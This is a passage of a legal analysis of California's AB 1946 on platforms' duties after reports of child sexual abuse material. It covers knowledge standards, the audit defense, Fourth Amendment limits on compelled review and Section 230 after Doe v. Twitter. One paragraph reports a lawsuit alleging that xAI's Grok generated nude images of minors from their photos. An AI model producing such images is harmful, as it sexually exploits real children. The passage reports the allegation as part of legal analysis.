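Section 3345.1, a separate part of the Civil Code, provides for much larger sums. A platform that knowingly facilitates, aids or abets the commercial sexual exploitation of a minor must pay between $1 million and $4 million for each act. An earlier version of AB 1946 would have raised the range to between $1.5 million and $4.5 million, but legislators dropped the increase.

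The section also protects "nonminor dependents", who are young adults still in foster care. Coverage depends on the victim's age when the exploitation happened, so an adult can sue over what happened to her at 15.

AB 1394 added the rules for platforms in 2023. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1394* (2023) describes an earlier, stricter version that also covered reckless and negligent conduct. The enacted law requires knowledge, so the rule on what a platform is deemed to know is very important.

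AB 1394 required four consecutive months of reports, and the material had to show the person reporting it. From January, one report by anyone can be enough to prove that a company knew about the material, provided that it was in fact CSAM, was on the platform, and first appeared there after 1 January 2025. Victims can also prove knowledge in other ways, for example with a company's internal emails.

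The June Senate analysis defended the change by arguing that platforms already know people use their services to trade CSAM and traffic children. That is a reasonable argument against a four-month wait, but knowing that a problem exists is different from knowing about a particular crime, and a single report about one image is weak evidence that a company knew someone was trafficking a child.

The new rule settles only the question of knowledge. The victim must still prove three things:

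- **Commercial exploitation took place.** Somebody must have acted to gain money, property or another benefit from a minor's sexual act.
- **The victim was a user of the platform.** The law refers to harm to "minor users", which seems to leave out a toddler with no account.
- **The platform's design contributed substantially.** A feature or system that the company deployed must have been a "substantial factor" in causing the exploitation.

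If a boy posts a fake nude of a classmate as a joke, the platform may owe damages for blocking it late, but not $1 million under section 3345.1, because nobody was paid. The result could be different if an adult sold sexual images of a 15-year-old user and the platform's recommendation system helped the seller reach her. Her lawyers would still have to show that the system made a difference, since its presence on the same service would not be enough.

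SB 1276 may also affect this section, whose examples of commercial exploitation include sexual exploitation as CANRA defines it. SB 1276 adds AI-generated matter to that definition. The effect is probably small, since a wholly AI-generated image doesn't involve a sexual act of a minor.

### The audit defense

A platform can avoid liability under section 3345.1 by running an audit program. It must audit its designs, algorithms and features at least twice a year for anything that could contribute to commercial sexual exploitation. Within 30 days of completing an audit, it must take action designed to reduce or remove the foreseeable risks, and within 90 days it must give every board member a copy of the audit and a description of that action.

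From January, a platform that wants to use the defense must also send its audits to the Attorney General, and to local public lawyers who ask for them. Other platforms don't have to share their audits. The defense doesn't protect a platform from the penalties and damages in section 3273.67.

The defense is generous. The law doesn't require an outside auditor or set a standard for the audit, and the company's response must be "designed" to reduce the risk but doesn't have to work. The company must send the Attorney General its audits, but not the description of its response that it gives its board. The law sets no deadline for filing, so a company could argue that it qualifies by filing everything shortly before trial, although a judge might not agree.

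A journalist can't use California's public records law to get the confidential audits from the Attorney General. But the confidentiality rule doesn't expressly prevent a victim from requesting an audit in her lawsuit. A platform that uses the defense would struggle to withhold the audit, because it has to prove what the audit covered and what the platform did afterwards.

### What industry and prosecutors said

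The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association did not formally oppose the bill, but they objected to giving the audits to public lawyers and to the shorter deadlines. They also wanted to consider whether the new enforcement powers, along with hash matching and human review, would upset the constitutional balance in AB 1394. The Senate committee noted that the groups had not contacted its staff or suggested amendments.

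Legislators answered some of these concerns by making the audits confidential and relaxing some of the deadlines. The objection to the deadlines is still partly valid for small companies. A forum owner who is in the hospital for a week could miss the blocking deadline by several days, and would have to prove that better planning couldn't have prevented the delay.

The California District Attorneys Association argued that social media companies had found loopholes that let them "ignore requests with impunity". It supported public lawsuits because they take the burden off victims and their families. This argument is strong because a 14-year-old who wants an image removed may not want to spend two years in court talking about it.

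The four-month rule applied only to knowledge of commercial exploitation, and AB 1394 set separate, shorter deadlines for blocking reported CSAM. The association was therefore wrong when it told the committee that the rule let companies knowingly leave CSAM online for at least four months before trying to remove it.

District attorneys might not bring many of these cases. The Assembly committee said most of their offices have no civil enforcement unit and suggested leaving district attorneys out of the bill. Legislators kept them in, but the Attorney General and the lawyers for large cities and counties are more likely to have the staff to sue.

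### No known cases under AB 1394

No lawsuit or other enforcement action under AB 1394 appears to have been reported since the law took effect in January 2025. A case in a county court could have gone unnoticed, and a company could have settled privately before anyone sued. The Senate committee also found no lawsuits challenging the law.

This silence is poor evidence that platforms complied. The Children's Advocacy Institute tested four phone apps and first published the results in *Child Cruelty by Design* (2025), which concluded that none met even basic standards of accessibility. The report also noted that legislators had granted the platforms' request to delay AB 1394 by a year so they could change their apps. The institute called for immediate regulatory enforcement, but AB 1394 gave government lawyers no power to seek penalties.

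Victims also had difficulty enforcing the law because they could sue only if they had found the reporting tool and used it themselves. Lawyers may have worried about Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from many claims over what users post. In *The Price of Protection*, Humeston (2025) argued that Congress must amend Section 230 before California's law can fully work.

Government lawyers have also sued platforms under other laws. In February, Los Angeles County sued the gaming platform Roblox, alleging that it had exposed children to sexual content and grooming while advertising itself as safe (Los Angeles County's *LA County Sues Roblox for Unfair and Deceptive Business Practices*, 2026). The county's complaint, *People v. Roblox*, alleges public nuisance, false advertising and unfair competition. The last two carry penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total can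 be large if a court counts each affected child separately. AB 1946 will give the county a more direct claim against any covered platform that mishandles CSAM reports.

Private lawyers have also turned to other laws. In March, three minors filed a proposed class action in federal court in California over sexual images that Grok allegedly made from their pictures. They are suing partly under California's unfair competition law, according to *Minors Sue XAI Over Grok's Alleged Creation Of Illegal Nude Images* (Mealey's, 2026). Lieff Cabraser (2026), one of the firms representing them, says they are also suing under the federal trafficking statute and Masha's Law, which lets victims of certain child sex crimes sue for damages. The firm says thousands of minors were affected, but no court has tested that figure.

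That case is mainly about making images, while AB 1946 is about what a platform does after a report. The closest existing case is against X, over its tools for reporting child exploitation and its failure to report CSAM it knew about. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *9th Circuit Court Rules X (Twitter) Does Not Have Full Section 230* says a federal appeals court allowed some of those claims to proceed. The claims that can proceed rest on product liability and negligence, so the case won't show how a court would apply AB 1394.

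## Whether federal law limits California's rules

Federal law probably makes AB 1946's 48-hour blocking deadline hard to enforce. The main obstacle is Section 230, the 1996 law that shields platforms from many claims over what users post. A 2025 ruling in two boys' lawsuit against Twitter shows why, but it suggests that California can still require a reporting mechanism and written notices.

The Fourth Amendment might let a criminal defendant keep an image out of evidence because California made the platform look at it. It is unlikely to stop the state from enforcing AB 1946 against the platform.

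### What counts as a private search

The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches. If a company looks through a user's files on its own initiative and gives police what it finds, police can look at the same things without a warrant. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), freight company employees opened a damaged package, found white powder and called a federal drug agent. The Supreme Court allowed the agent's inspection because he learned nothing from it that the employees hadn't already learned.

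Police can lose this protection by looking further than the company did. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google reported email attachments whose hashes matched known CSAM, and police opened them although no Google employee had looked at Wilson's copies. The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, which covers California, held that police needed a warrant. The Second Circuit agreed in *United States v. Maher* (2024), comparing a digital file to a sealed container. In March 2026, the Fourth Circuit joined them in a case about Google Drive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cloud File Search Needs Warrant, Circuit Says in Widening Split* (2026).

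The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits disagree. In *United States of America v. Richard Edward Brillhart*, Judge Kevin Newsom (2026) reasoned that a Google employee had already identified the same image in another account, so the hash match only saved somebody from looking again. This reasoning is persuasive for exact hashes but less so for perceptual ones.

Federal courts in California must follow *Wilson*, but state courts don't have to. In 2020, a California appeals court upheld the search of Wilson's files.

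These limits probably apply to NCMEC as well as the police. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter found a match for one of an email's four attachments, but NCMEC opened the email and viewed all four. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, held that NCMEC was a governmental entity or agent. Congress had given it special duties and legal permission to receive and view CSAM. The Second Circuit agreed about NCMEC's status in 2025 but still let prosecutors use evidence that the messaging app Kik had found, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *Second Circuit clarifies that independent actions taken by ECSPs*.

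### When the government makes a company search

A company can also become an agent of the government. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required railroads to test some employees for drugs and allowed them to test others. *Digital Dog Sniffers* (Park, 2025) explains that the Court held that these rules made the private railroads government agents. If companies could not count as government agents, a government could avoid the need for a warrant by ordering a company to do the search.

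A compelled search can be constitutional. The Court upheld the railroad tests because their purpose was safety. But in 2001 it ruled against a public hospital that had tested pregnant patients for cocaine and given the results to police. If a search violates the Fourth Amendment, a court can exclude the evidence it produced and often any later evidence that depends on it.

Park found that every federal appeals court to consider whether section 2258A makes companies government agents has held that it doesn't. The Ninth Circuit explained, "Mandated reporting is different than mandated searching."

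Recent rulings follow the same approach. In February, Wisconsin's highest court held that Google's scan of a user's files was a private search, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW holds that ESP was not acting as government agent* (2026). In May, the Seventh Circuit reached a similar result in a case involving a cloud storage company. The court noted that the user had agreed to terms allowing the company to review stored data, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Blocker* (2026).

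None of these rulings involved a state law that told the company to look.

### The mandate that California dropped

The June version of AB 1946 would have required hash matching for every report and, in some cases, human review. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that this was a state mandate to "hash-match or visually inspect" reported material without a warrant, so the private-search exception to the Fourth Amendment's warrant requirement might not apply. Because the Fourth Amendment was outside its jurisdiction, the committee suggested only that the bill's author keep working with interested groups.

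TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer and Communications Industry Association had raised the issue in April. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they called the constitutional balance in AB 1394 "careful, but tenuous" and said they didn't want a criminal defendant to overturn a conviction because of evidence collected under the bill. This was a fair concern, though the groups also had their own reasons to want fewer duties.

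Legislators addressed only half of the committee's warning in August, when they deleted the hash-matching requirement but kept the requirement that a person look at certain images.

California also still rewards hash matching, since a platform must collect hashes from NCMEC and remove matching material to qualify for the $75,000 cap on damages. *Skinner* covered tests that the railroads could choose not to run, so a defendant might argue that California is similarly encouraging searches. This argument looks weak because large platforms were scanning for CSAM for their own reasons long before AB 1394 introduced the cap.

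### Does required human review cause the same problem?

Suppose a boy in Fresno sends a friend an unencrypted private message with an image of a classmate, altered with AI to show the classmate in sexually explicit conduct. The friend reports the image to the platform, a reviewer opens it, and the platform sends a report to NCMEC. Prosecutors charge the boy, and his lawyer asks the court to exclude the image.

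The lawyer has a respectable argument that California now mandates searching, whereas the Ninth Circuit accepted section 2258A because it mandates only reporting. California requires the platform to have a person look at the image and can seek up to $250,000 a day if nobody does. Federal law then requires the platform to report what that person saw to an organization that two appeals courts treat as part of the government.

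Prosecutors have a good answer in this case, because the boy sent the image to his friend. People who send something to someone else generally take the risk that the recipient will pass it on. If he had posted the image publicly, he would have even less basis for claiming it was private.

They could also argue that the platform would have looked at the material anyway. Under the Ninth Circuit's usual test, courts consider whether the government knew of and accepted the search, and whether the company was trying to help police or had its own purpose. Many platforms already let all users report CSAM, as the industry groups acknowledged in April. A platform that reviewed such reports before 2027 is very unlikely to have started because of AB 1946.

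Another reply is that AB 1946 lets the platform block the image without looking at it. But the platform must still give the user a final determination, so this reply helps prosecutors less than it seems to.

AB 1946's purpose also helps prosecutors, because the law is mainly meant to get images taken down and doesn't separately order platforms to send anything to police. A court might see it as closer to the railway safety rules than to the hospital's drug tests. But the lowest damages cap depends partly on reporting to NCMEC, so the law isn't completely separate from criminal investigation.

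The defense would have a much stronger case if the person who made the report had never been given access to the image. Suppose a girl hears from her ex-boyfriend's brother that her ex-boyfriend keeps sexual pictures of her in a private album on a social network. She can report them if she reasonably believes they are there, and his account name may be enough to locate them. The ex-boyfriend hasn't given up his privacy by sharing the pictures, so if a reviewer opens the album only because California requires it, the platform looks much more like the railroads in *Skinner*.

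Even then, the court might admit the evidence. In *Illinois v. Krull* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed evidence that an officer found while reasonably relying on a statute later held unconstitutional. The Second and Fourth Circuits also let prosecutors use the evidence in *Maher* and the Google Drive case, despite finding that police had needed a warrant.

The human review requirement is therefore unlikely to undo many convictions and will probably help police more often than it hurts them. But if the reviewer was acting for the state, getting a warrant afterward wouldn't fully solve the problem. The defense could argue that police obtained the warrant only because of the unconstitutional search.

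Platforms can reduce this risk by making human review part of their own policies and terms of service. If a defendant's challenge succeeded, the platform would still have to block the image, and the girl could still sue.

### What Section 230 protects

Under Section 230, a website may not "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. States also cannot impose liability under laws that are inconsistent with Section 230. Courts in the Ninth Circuit usually find a company immune if it can comply with a law only by monitoring or removing other people's posts.

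The immunity doesn't cover content that the company creates, even in part. A social network would therefore have a weaker defense over an image its own chatbot generated than over a photograph a user uploaded. How far this applies to generative AI is unsettled, since the user also contributes a prompt.

Section 230 has an exception for federal criminal law, and a 2018 law called FOSTA added one for some sex-trafficking claims. Neither covers a civil case under AB 1946.

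### The ruling in *Doe v. Twitter*

The Ninth Circuit applied these rules to reports of CSAM in August 2025, in *Doe 1 v. Twitter, Inc* (Forrest, 2025). It assumed that the account given by the two boys who sued was true, as courts do when deciding whether to dismiss a case. When one of them was 13, a trafficker posing as a classmate on Snapchat got him and a friend to send nude images. The trafficker then blackmailed them into making more. A video of the images later appeared on Twitter and spread around their high school.

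One boy and his mother both reported the video to Twitter, and the boy sent his identification. Twitter replied that it had reviewed the posts and found no violation of its policies. The posts received more than 150,000 views. Twitter removed the posts and reported them to NCMEC nine days after the first report, and only after the Department of Homeland Security intervened.

The court held that Section 230 protected Twitter from the claim that it should have blocked the video while reviewing the complaint, because deciding whether to remove somebody else's post is what a publisher does. The protection applied even though the video was child pornography and Twitter had looked at it. The court also rejected claims over search features and hashtags that allegedly helped people find such material.

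Two claims survived. The boys could sue over a reporting tool that was allegedly too hard to use, because Twitter could improve the tool without monitoring or removing posts. They could also sue over the late report to NCMEC, because once Twitter knew what the video showed, it could report the crime whether or not it took the video down.

The court didn't decide whether these claims are valid under California law. On 18 May, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the boys' appeal (docket for *John Doe, et al., Petitioners v. X Corp., fka Twitter, Inc*, 2026). NCOSE says in *Supreme Court Declines Crucial Twitter Lawsuit; Congress Must Step In* that its lawyers, who represent the boys, will pursue the two surviving claims in the trial court.

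### Which AB 1946 duties would survive?

| Duty under AB 1946 | Likely result under Section 230 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a clear reporting mechanism | Enforceable | *Doe* allowed a very similar claim |
| Have a person review certain reports | Uncertain | The platform must look at a user's content, but need not remove it |
| Block the image and look for copies | Probably unenforceable | *Doe* treated removal as a publisher's decision |
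| Confirm in writing what the platform has done | Probably enforceable | The platform only has to describe its own actions |
| Send a final determination | Less certain | The platform may have to review the image first |

**The reporting mechanism** is the requirement federal law is least likely to block. The boys complained that Twitter's form didn't accept reports about private messages, and the court gave fixing this as an example of a change Twitter could make without monitoring content. AB 1946 requires reporting mechanisms to cover unencrypted private messages.

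In *The Ninth Circuit Finds Two New Ways to Undermine Section 230*, Goldman argues that the court drew a false distinction, because people report content to get the platform to remove it. He expects every plaintiff to claim that the platform's reporting system was deficient. His criticism has merit for private lawsuits, where a victim's real complaint is usually that the image stayed up. It is weaker against AB 1946, which lets public lawyers seek penalties for a hidden or broken reporting form even if no image is involved.

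The outcome for **human review** is harder to predict. When the court allowed the NCMEC claim, it noted that the boys hadn't argued that Twitter had to review every report. California does require some reviews. A platform could argue that looking at reported images is a form of monitoring. The state could answer that the platform only has to look at a particular image that somebody has already complained about, and can then decide what to do with it.

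**Blocking** is probably the duty victims care about most, and it is the most at risk under federal law. California could argue that Section 230 shouldn't protect a platform that leaves up illegal material after a specific report, but the Ninth Circuit rejected much the same argument in a case about a video of real children. The duty to look for copies has the same weakness and requires more monitoring.

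State courts don't have to follow *Doe*, but they may not help the state much. In 2018, California's Supreme Court considered an order requiring Yelp to remove defamatory reviews. Three of the seven justices concluded that Section 230 prohibited the order, and a fourth agreed that Yelp didn't have to comply, but for a different reason.

**The notices** should mostly survive a challenge under federal law, because telling a user what happened to her report doesn't require the platform to change anyone's post. The final determination is more open to challenge because it requires the platform to decide whether the image is CSAM. If the platform lies about having blocked an image, the fraud claim that AB 1946 preserves would have a better chance than a claim over the failure to block, because the user would be suing over the platform's own words.

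The duty to provide a reporting mechanism is the one most likely to survive a challenge under federal law, but victims can't use AB 1946 to sue for damages if the mechanism is bad. The Attorney General and local public lawyers can seek penalties in that case. Victims can sue over late blocking, but a court may dismiss the claim.

Under *Doe*, victims may have other ways to sue. A victim who can't find the reporting form could bring a product liability claim, and a victim could sue for negligence if the platform didn't promptly report her image to NCMEC. Both claims depend on unresolved questions of state law, and neither provides AB 1946's statutory damages.

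The larger claims for facilitating commercial sexual exploitation face a similar problem. They require proof that a platform's design was a substantial factor in the exploitation, and *Doe* rejected claims over ordinary search and hashtag features. FOSTA's civil exception is for claims under federal trafficking law, so it doesn't cover damages under California's own law.

The Senate Judiciary Committee didn't discuss *Doe* in June. It decided that AB 1946 didn't need an entirely new constitutional analysis because the bill amended AB 1394, which the committee had examined in 2023. That was too optimistic, since *Doe* was decided two years after the earlier analysis. There is no known challenge to AB 1394, but that doesn't show the law would survive one.

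AB 1946 is severable, so a court could strike down the blocking duty and leave the rest in force. Platforms would still have strong reasons to remove CSAM, including the risk of federal prosecution. For intimate images of identifiable minors, they might also have to comply with the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

### Do other federal laws replace California's?

Congress can override a state law by saying so, by taking over a whole area of regulation, or by passing a law that conflicts with the state's. Section 2258A doesn't clearly do any of these things. A platform could argue that Congress chose not to make companies search, and that California's human review rule interferes with that choice. But the federal clause on searching begins "Nothing in this section", so it limits what section 2258A requires without prohibiting states from requiring more.

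A related law, 18 U.S.C. 2258B, generally protects companies from lawsuits over how they carry out their federal reporting and preservation duties. It would help a platform sued for sending a report to NCMEC, but it probably wouldn't protect one that never answered a user in California.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't expressly override state removal laws either. The Senate committee reasonably argued that adopting the Act's definitions and 48-hour deadline should make a conflict less likely. A platform can comply with both laws by meeting whichever deadline comes first, but California's 10-day extension for an outage may not extend the federal deadline.

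Matching the federal deadline doesn't solve California's Section 230 problem. Congress created the immunity in Section 230, so it can require platforms to remove images despite that immunity, but California can't.

**Federal action against state AI laws** is a smaller threat to California's rules. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed his advisers to draft a bill that would override many of those laws. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so this one doesn't affect the validity of AB 1946 or SB 1276.

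Under the order's child-safety exception, the advisers may not propose overriding otherwise lawful state protections for children, but the exception doesn't expressly prevent the task force from suing over those protections.

AB 1946 would still be a strange target for the task force, because it applies to CSAM whether somebody used a camera or AI to make it, and platforms must follow the same procedure for both. Its references to AI-generated images are most likely to attract attention. But a federal law that overrode state regulation of AI developers wouldn't obviously affect a social network's reporting form, and it would be even less likely to affect a teacher's duty to call the police.

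### What supporters and industry groups argued

Supporters focused on platforms' failure to comply and said little about federal law. The Children's Advocacy Institute told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that a business with "even a molecule of morality" wouldn't need a law like this, an argument that doesn't address Section 230.

The Organization for Social Media Safety sponsored AB 2481, which created a reporting process for school leaders and licensed mental health professionals from January 2026. The group said that nearly all of the platforms covered by that law still didn't appear to be offering the process properly. It is an interested party, and the committee's summary doesn't explain how the group checked. If the group is right, another reporting law won't achieve much unless somebody can enforce it.

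The California District Attorneys Association supported the June version of AB 1946, which still required hash matching. A rule that leads courts to exclude evidence would hurt prosecutors most, so the association's support suggests it didn't see the risk as serious. But the committee's excerpt from its letter doesn't mention the Fourth Amendment.

The committees' summaries of the industry groups' concerns mention the First and Fourth Amendments but not Section 230, which is probably platforms' best defense against the blocking duty. Neither the Assembly privacy committee's analysis nor the Senate Judiciary Committee's lists NetChoice, another technology trade group, as a supporter, an opponent or a group with concerns.

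In a brief asking the Supreme Court to consider *Doe*, NCMEC (2026) argued that the ruling would make it harder to get full cooperation from platforms. NCMEC often has to persuade companies to remove images, and broad immunity gives it less leverage. The brief took no position on AB 1946.

### No known lawsuit over AB 1946

No lawsuit challenging AB 1946 appears to have been reported by early December 2026. Google, Meta and TikTok have sued over AB 1709, the law in the same package that restricts "addictive" features for users under 16. They filed separate cases in federal courts in San Francisco, Los Angeles and San Jose (Ortutay, 2026, *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children*). They rely on the First Amendment and Section 230.

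The companies challenging AB 1709 object to its limits on how platforms present ordinary content. They argue that the law overrides editorial discretion and parents' choices, according to The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026). Lecher's *California's new teen social media law challenged in court* (2026) describes the cases as attempts to stop the ban on addictive features before it takes effect in January. An order blocking AB 1709 wouldn't block AB 1946, even though both laws take effect on the same day.

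NetChoice is also in court against California, but over AB 56, a 2025 law on social media warning labels that isn't part of the September package. Bilyk (2026) reported on that case in October in *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*.

Platforms may prefer not to challenge a law about child abuse images before anyone enforces it. They can wait until the state or a victim sues over late blocking, then raise Section 230 as a defense. The first ruling on AB 1946 could therefore come well after January. Until then, a platform that ignores the 48-hour deadline risks accumulating daily penalties.
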